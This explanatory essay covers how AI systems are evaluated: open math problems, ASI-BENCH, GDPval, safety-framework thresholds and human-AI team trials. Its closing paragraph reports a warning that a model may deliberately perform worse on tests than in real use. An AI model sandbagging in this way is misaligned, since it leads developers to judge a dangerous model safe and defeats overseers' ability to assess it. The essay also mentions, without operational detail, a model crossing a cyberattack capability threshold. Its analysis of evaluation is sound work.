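Open problems in mathematics avoid some of the usual faults of benchmarks. No answer key can leak into the training data, and a solution goes beyond what people had achieved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were resolved, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

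That count is strong evidence that something has changed in mathematics, but turning it into a score for a model requires knowing how many problems the model tried. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, each costing less than $2,000, Willison (2026) noted that it had not reported how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The rate can be calculated for the October release, in which OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 372 of them, or 9%. Only 63% of those are full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

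Fixed lists of problems give very different success rates. In June 2026, the First Proof project gathered 30 mathematicians at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the problems got a passing grade across four AI systems. According to a comment on Understanding AI, AI had solved three of the 50 open problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection by August. The rates differ partly because the problems do, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

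The choice of list matters too. A website devoted to the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed the status of 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) explains that someone had solved some of these years earlier, and that Erdős had stated some problems so unclearly that the site's founder had to work out the most sensible version. Weighting the problems is also hard. djbinder weights them by mentions in papers, while ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models judge which of two problems is more important. A list also becomes less useful over time, because later models can learn the published solutions and the remaining problems are probably harder.

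In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

This objection concerns construct validity. When a person proved a famous conjecture, the proof usually came with ideas that others could learn, so counting solutions was a fair way to measure growth in understanding. That is no longer true when a proof is millions of lines of Lean. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's October papers could use them for all sorts of further work, some of it practical, but he adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI.

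The count is still a good measure of whether machines can settle questions that people could not. To measure understanding, evaluators would need a different test, such as whether mathematicians who study a machine's proof can then solve a related problem without it.

### Research with less guidance

A solved problem also doesn't show how much of the work the machine did itself. *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on the same research task with different amounts of help. The benchmark has 60 projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to medicine, and took more than 31,000 hours of human work to build. In one project, the system has to predict how a physical quantity spreads and changes over a surface. With full guidance, it receives the governing equation and a procedure for solving it. At the second level, it is told only what type of equation and method to use. At the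 third, it gets only the data, the goal and the required outputs. The last level adds irrelevant information.

| Guidance | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Goal, data and distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from removing the procedure. Knowing the name of the right method raised scores by only 2.5 points on average, so the systems had more trouble turning a method into working research than choosing one. The harness, which is the software around the model, mattered more than knowing the name. Kimi K2.7, for example, averaged 19.7 across the four levels with one harness and 27.3 with another.

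Zhou and colleagues conclude that current systems depend heavily on human guidance. But even with the full procedure, the average system lost 49 of 100 points, twice the drop from removing the guidance. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from difficulty carrying out research, rather than from doing it independently. Although the benchmark's name refers to artificial superintelligence, people can check the work it grades. Experts prepared a reference solution for every project, and programs score the outputs by criteria fixed in advance. Researchers could combine the method of withdrawing help with formal proof or quick checks to test independence on problems that no expert has solved.

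### Work that none of these methods reaches

Suppose a government asks an AI system for a plan to reform its pensions over thirty years. Nobody can formally define a good plan or quickly test whether this one is good. Critics can catch a wrong sum or a misread law, but the most important disagreements, such as how much the young should give up for the old, are not about an error in a single line. A plan can also be consistent and still be bad. Marro and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method would work for policy analysis, ethical reasoning and creative writing. METR's judgment tasks, such as designing useful evaluations, are hard to grade for the same reasons.

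Waiting for results helps only with some work. If a court keeps a suspect in jail because a model predicts another crime, nobody will find out whether the suspect would have committed it. Fluri and colleagues also point to predictions that change what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. A pension plan takes decades to show its effects, and even then nobody can observe what a different plan would have done. For such work, evaluators still rely on the opinions of people, who may be less able than the system they are judging.

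## Which decisions need a comparison with people?

People who use evaluations usually have a more specific question than how intelligent a machine is. An employer wants to know whether it can do a job, and a safety team wants to know whether it could help someone build a weapon. Each question needs a different measurement, and some don't require any data on human performance.

| Purpose | What to measure, and on what scale | Need for human results | Common mistake |
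|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which work AI can take over | Share of real tasks done acceptably, with the cost and time per accepted result | Yes, from people who do the work now | Relying on exam scores |
| Judging whether a system is dangerous | Harm it makes possible, or help it gives to a stated kind of person | Only to measure the help | Waiting for human level |
| Deciding whether to deploy it for a job | Errors and outcomes in the actual workflow, as rates | Usually, from current practice | Relying on a general ability score |
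| Tracking progress over time | Ability on a scale that links old and new tests | No | Using a percentile or win rate that runs out |
| Studying minds | Match with people's errors and spread of answers | Yes, people are the target | Rewarding accuracy |

### Forecasting which work AI can take over

An employer choosing between a machine and a person has to know how well each would do the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For example, an accountant has to prepare a profit-and-loss report for a concert tour. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

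For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of its comparisons.

By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had beaten or tied with professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra that September.

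Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* still uses the tasks, but compares models with each other. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with an Elo rating of 1866, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, it should win about 82% of comparisons between the two. The rating can keep rising after models outdo every professional, but an employer can't use it to tell how either model compares with their staff.

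GDPval's tasks are also easier than a real job. The instructions contain everything the worker needs to know, and the worker gets only one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. The benchmark leaves out tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, unwritten knowledge or proprietary software. Graders may also have given too much weight to presentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won more often with PDFs, spreadsheets and slides than with plain text, and suggests that neat layouts may have influenced the graders.

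A model can also beat a professional's version and still fail to meet the requirements. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on professional documents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 30.7%, according to Surge AI, which made the benchmark. Evaluators grade that work against detailed criteria, not against a person's attempt. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between their scores doesn't show how much the grading method matters. But a forecaster needs to know whether a score measures a model against people or against a set of requirements.

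Cost and speed matter as much as quality, because a company might accept slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that models completed GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster than the experts, but someone still has to check the result. Suppose checking takes one hour, and the professional does the seven-hour task from scratch whenever the model's version isn't good enough. If we treat the win-or-tie rate as the share of acceptable work, the expected time is 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours, at a rate of 47.6%, and about 2.1 hours at 84.9%. Using the model is then 1.5 times as fast as having the professional do the task alone in the first case, and 3.4 times as fast in the second. If checking still took an hour, the model would save no time on a task that a person could do in an hour.

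*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) combines these factors. It credits a system with a task's dollar value only if the system's work wins or ties, but charges it for the computing and energy used in every attempt. The dollar value is the time a professional needs for the task multiplied by the median wage. This method counts the cost of retries but values failed work at zero. An audit that misses a fraud can cost far more than the auditor's wages, so a forecast for risky work also has to include the harm that failures cause. The study also relies on AI judges, which agreed with one another in only 72% to 77% of cases.

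### Judging whether a system is dangerous

Developers of leading models publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance which capabilities call for stronger protections. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

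The table paraphrases some of the thresholds. Anthropic's come from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the one from Google DeepMind.

| Developer | A model crosses the threshold if it can | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Help to a person |
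| Anthropic | Replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind | Help to a team |
| OpenAI | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical computer systems and develop working attacks without human intervention | Effect |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result | Effect |
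| Anthropic | Double the pace of AI progress | Effect |

A system can cross such a threshold while it is well below human level in other ways. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the threshold for attacks on computer systems. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Yet Astra failed most of the hard counting questions in *HumanSightBench*, and even its successor fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, so a safety team that waited for general human-level ability would have acted too late.

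Other thresholds are far above that level. One of Anthropic's is doubling the pace of AI progress, which it defines as two years' normal progress in one. A machine that matched the median adult at everything would be a poor AI researcher, and a thousand copies would probably not double the pace. If better hardware and methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, the doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective. Anthropic also considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

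Evaluators still need a comparison with people when a threshold concerns how much a model helps someone, because they have to compare what that person can do with and without it. OpenAI's baseline for a novice is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's for a weapons team is the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year matters because each new model might seem to add little when compared with its immediate predecessor, even after the total help had become very large.

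An exam score is a poor substitute for this comparison. A model might match a professor on a biology exam and still be of little use to a novice who can't carry out laboratory work. Measuring the effect directly is difficult too, since nobody can test a weapon to find out. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Thresholds based on a model's effects are therefore the right ones to use, but judging whether a model has crossed one can be less precise than scoring it on a benchmark.

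### Deployment, progress and the study of minds

For a decision about deployment, the evaluator should test the whole workflow. Burnell and colleagues, who propose percentiles for ten mental faculties, warn that cognitive tests cannot replace this kind of testing. Cognitive tests can help explain why a system fails at a job, but the job may also depend on things they don't measure, such as how fast the system responds or how willing it is to take risks. For example, a self-driving car is no use if it identifies every hazard correctly but two seconds late.

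Whether to compare a machine with people depends on who or what would do the job otherwise. A bank that now has clerks check transactions should compare the machine with them, counting the mistakes the clerks make. No person could close a valve within 50 milliseconds, so an engineer choosing a machine for that job needs to know only whether it meets the time limit and how often it fails.

Tracking progress requires a scale whose steps stay comparable from year to year. A win rate against professionals doesn't provide one, because equal gains in strength add fewer percentage points as the rate approaches 100%. On GDPval, the rate rose from 47.6% to 84.9%, with ties treated as wins. A second gain of the same size on an Elo-type scale would raise it only to about 97%, an increase of 12 percentage points instead of 37, and someone who looked only at percentages would think that progress had slowed.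 An index that links benchmarks through the models tested on them avoids this problem, as long as some tasks are still hard. Time horizons also avoid it, as long as people can finish the tasks.

A psychologist who uses a model to study the human mind should prefer one that forgets what people forget over one that scores higher.

### The Turing Trap

The choice of target may also influence what developers build, as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay about the goal of matching human intelligence. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what a person used to do, from augmentation, in which a machine lets a person do more or do something new. Augmented workers remain necessary and can bargain for a share of the gains, but workers whom machines can replace lose that bargaining power, and wealth and political influence pass to whoever controls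 the machines. He calls this a trap because those who lose out then lack the influence to change the arrangement.

Brynjolfsson also thinks copying people aims too low. If a machine had automated all the work of ancient Greece, people would have had plenty of pottery and tunics, but they would still have lacked most of what has improved life since, because it had not been invented. He argues that engineers, managers and governments all favour automation too much. Engineers take human performance as their goal, managers find it easier to replace a worker than to redesign the work, and tax systems often favour capital over labour.

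Brynjolfsson and Andreas Haupt proposed a remedy in 2025 called "centaur evaluations", after the chess term for a person who plays with a computer's help. Their aim, according to Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, is an economy in which human labour remains relevant. They suggest recruiting online workers, running permanent leaderboards for teams, and using randomised trials to measure how much a team gains when one of its parts changes. For example, half the participants could use a new model and the other half the old one.

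The argument depends on a distinction between augmentation and automation that often doesn't hold. Suppose software lets one accountant do the work of three. It augments that accountant and replaces the other two, unless demand for accounting triples. A test of the accountant working with the software would show a large improvement whether or not the other two kept their jobs. Team evaluations can therefore identify tools that make people more productive, but they can't show whether employers will need fewer people.

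### Testing people and AI together

Kulveit and colleagues support the proposal for another reason. They think tests of AI alone leave out abilities that make a good partner, such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty and helping someone learn. They cite Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that improving an AI's accuracy when it works alone can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people find it hard to predict when a complex model will be wrong.

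For example, a clerk might have time to handle 20 of every 100 insurance claims personally and get 95% of those right. Model A makes 12 mistakes per 100 claims, all among the 20 that are handwritten. Model B makes only 8, but they could be in any of the claims.

| | Mistakes by the model alone | Mistakes by the model and the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 1 |
| Model B | 8 | 7.4 |

With model A, the clerk takes all the handwritten claims and gets one wrong. With model B, the clerk has to pick 20 claims at random. On average, 6.4 of the model's mistakes remain among the other 80, and the clerk adds one, for a total of 7.4. The insurer should therefore buy A, even though B would rank higher on a benchmark.

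Kulveit and colleagues don't want to abandon tests of AI alone. They propose three tiers:

1. Standalone benchmarks screen for basic abilities quickly and cheaply.
2. Simulated partners, which are AI models trained to act like human users, help developers improve a system's teamwork.
3. Trials with real people assess systems that are close to deployment.

The researchers suggest a first trial using real problems from open-source software projects. Developers would work without AI, work with it in real time, or hand it tasks and review the results later. The AI would also work alone. The researchers would record how many problems each arrangement solved, how long it took, and how often people rightly accepted or rejected the AI's suggestions. They would also test the developers without AI before and after the trial to see whether their skills had improved or declined.

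Trials with people are slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues reply that only systems near deployment need them, and that shared platforms could spread the cost. They point out that medicine already has companies that specialise in recruiting trial participants. Speed is a harder problem, because a developer may release a new model before a trial of the old one has finished. Simulated partners are faster, but Kulveit and colleagues admit that they probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness and emotions. A hospital would want to know how a system performs with a tired user who clicks "accept" without reading, and a simulation may miss this.

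Results with people are also harder to reproduce. Researchers can reduce the noise with larger samples, or by having each person work both with and without the AI, so that differences between people cancel out. They also need to measure participants' skill at using AI, because it affects the result and may change from year to year. Team results are therefore better for deciding about a particular deployment than for tracking the progress of models, since a team's score may rise over two years because the model improved or because people learned to use it.

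Sometimes the person adds nothing to the AI's performance. The best chess programs are so much stronger than people that a grandmaster who overruled one would usually make its play worse. Kulveit and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but their trial would detect the problem because one group consists of the AI alone. They would still value what people learn and whether people keep a sense of control. Those are reasons to keep a person involved, but an employer who cares only about results may not want to pay for these benefits. If the law requires a person to approve each decision, evaluators should test the team even if the AI would do better alone, since the team will make the decisions.

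### Do benchmarks change what developers build?

There is good evidence that developers respond to benchmarks in small ways. When Patwardhan and colleagues saw that GPT-5 was losing comparisons on GDPval because of formatting errors, they wrote a prompt that told it to check its layouts. It then inspected its work visually in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt was general enough to help with other office work. The ARC contests likewise led teams to build systems for puzzles with little commercial use of their own.

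The larger claim, that solo benchmarks push the whole industry towards replacing people, has much less support. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that economic models of automation seldom examine the influence of leaderboards and benchmark design. Customers will pay for automation, which gives developers a strong reason to pursue it regardless of benchmarks. Developers can also choose which benchmark results to publish, as OpenAI did when it launched Astra without reporting a GDPval result.

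Usage data point slightly the other way. Kulveit and colleagues report that an automatic classifier counted 52% of tasks on Anthropic's models as augmenting people in 2026, up from 47% in 2025, although most benchmarks still tested AI alone. This is only weak evidence against their view, since the share might have risen faster with different benchmarks, and how people use a model is not the same as what its developer meant to build. A better test would be to offer teams of developers the same prize money for either a benchmark of AI alone or one of people and AI working together, and compare the systems they build. For now, the case for testing people and AI together is strongest where they will work together, regardless of how benchmarks affect the industry.

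### One system, two assessments

Suppose a hospital wants to use a general-purpose model to help junior doctors read X-rays at night, and the model's developer has to decide whether the model crosses the threshold for helping novices make biological weapons.

The hospital's target is the treatment patients receive. A medical benchmark such as HealthBench, which grades answers in 5,000 health conversations by doctors' criteria, could serve as a first screen, but it doesn't test doctors reading X-rays with a model's help. The hospital therefore runs a trial with its own doctors and patients. Out of every 1,000 X-rays, 100 show a fracture, and the results (invented for this example) are as follows:

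| | Missed fractures | False alarms | Correct readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 12 | 40 | 94.8% |
| Doctors with the model | 6 | 90 | 90.4% |

Overall accuracy falls, but the doctors miss half as many fractures. Each additional fracture they find comes with about eight more false alarms. The hospital may well accept that if a false alarm means only a second scan in the morning. It counts each kind of error per 1,000 patients and compares the results with those of its own doctors on the same shift. It doesn't need to know whether the model would outperform a leading radiologist if no radiologist works at night.

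The developer wants to measure how much additional harm the model makes possible. It recruits people with science degrees and gives them harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. Half may use the model, and the other half may use only the tools available in 2021. Suppose 3% succeed without the model and 9% with it. For the developer, this result could mean that the model triples the number of people capable of an attack, even though a hospital would never buy a system that failed 91% of the time. With only 100 people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance, so the developer would need a larger trial or a wide safety margin.

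The two assessments also need different test conditions. The hospital should test the model as its doctors will use it, with the standard safeguards and ordinary instructions, because patients will get its typical performance. The developer should look for the most help that a determined person could extract, by making repeated attempts and removing any safeguards that someone might get around. OpenAI also warns that a model may deliberately do worse on a test than in real use. That would lead the hospital to underrate a useful tool, and it could lead the developer to judge a dangerous model safe.
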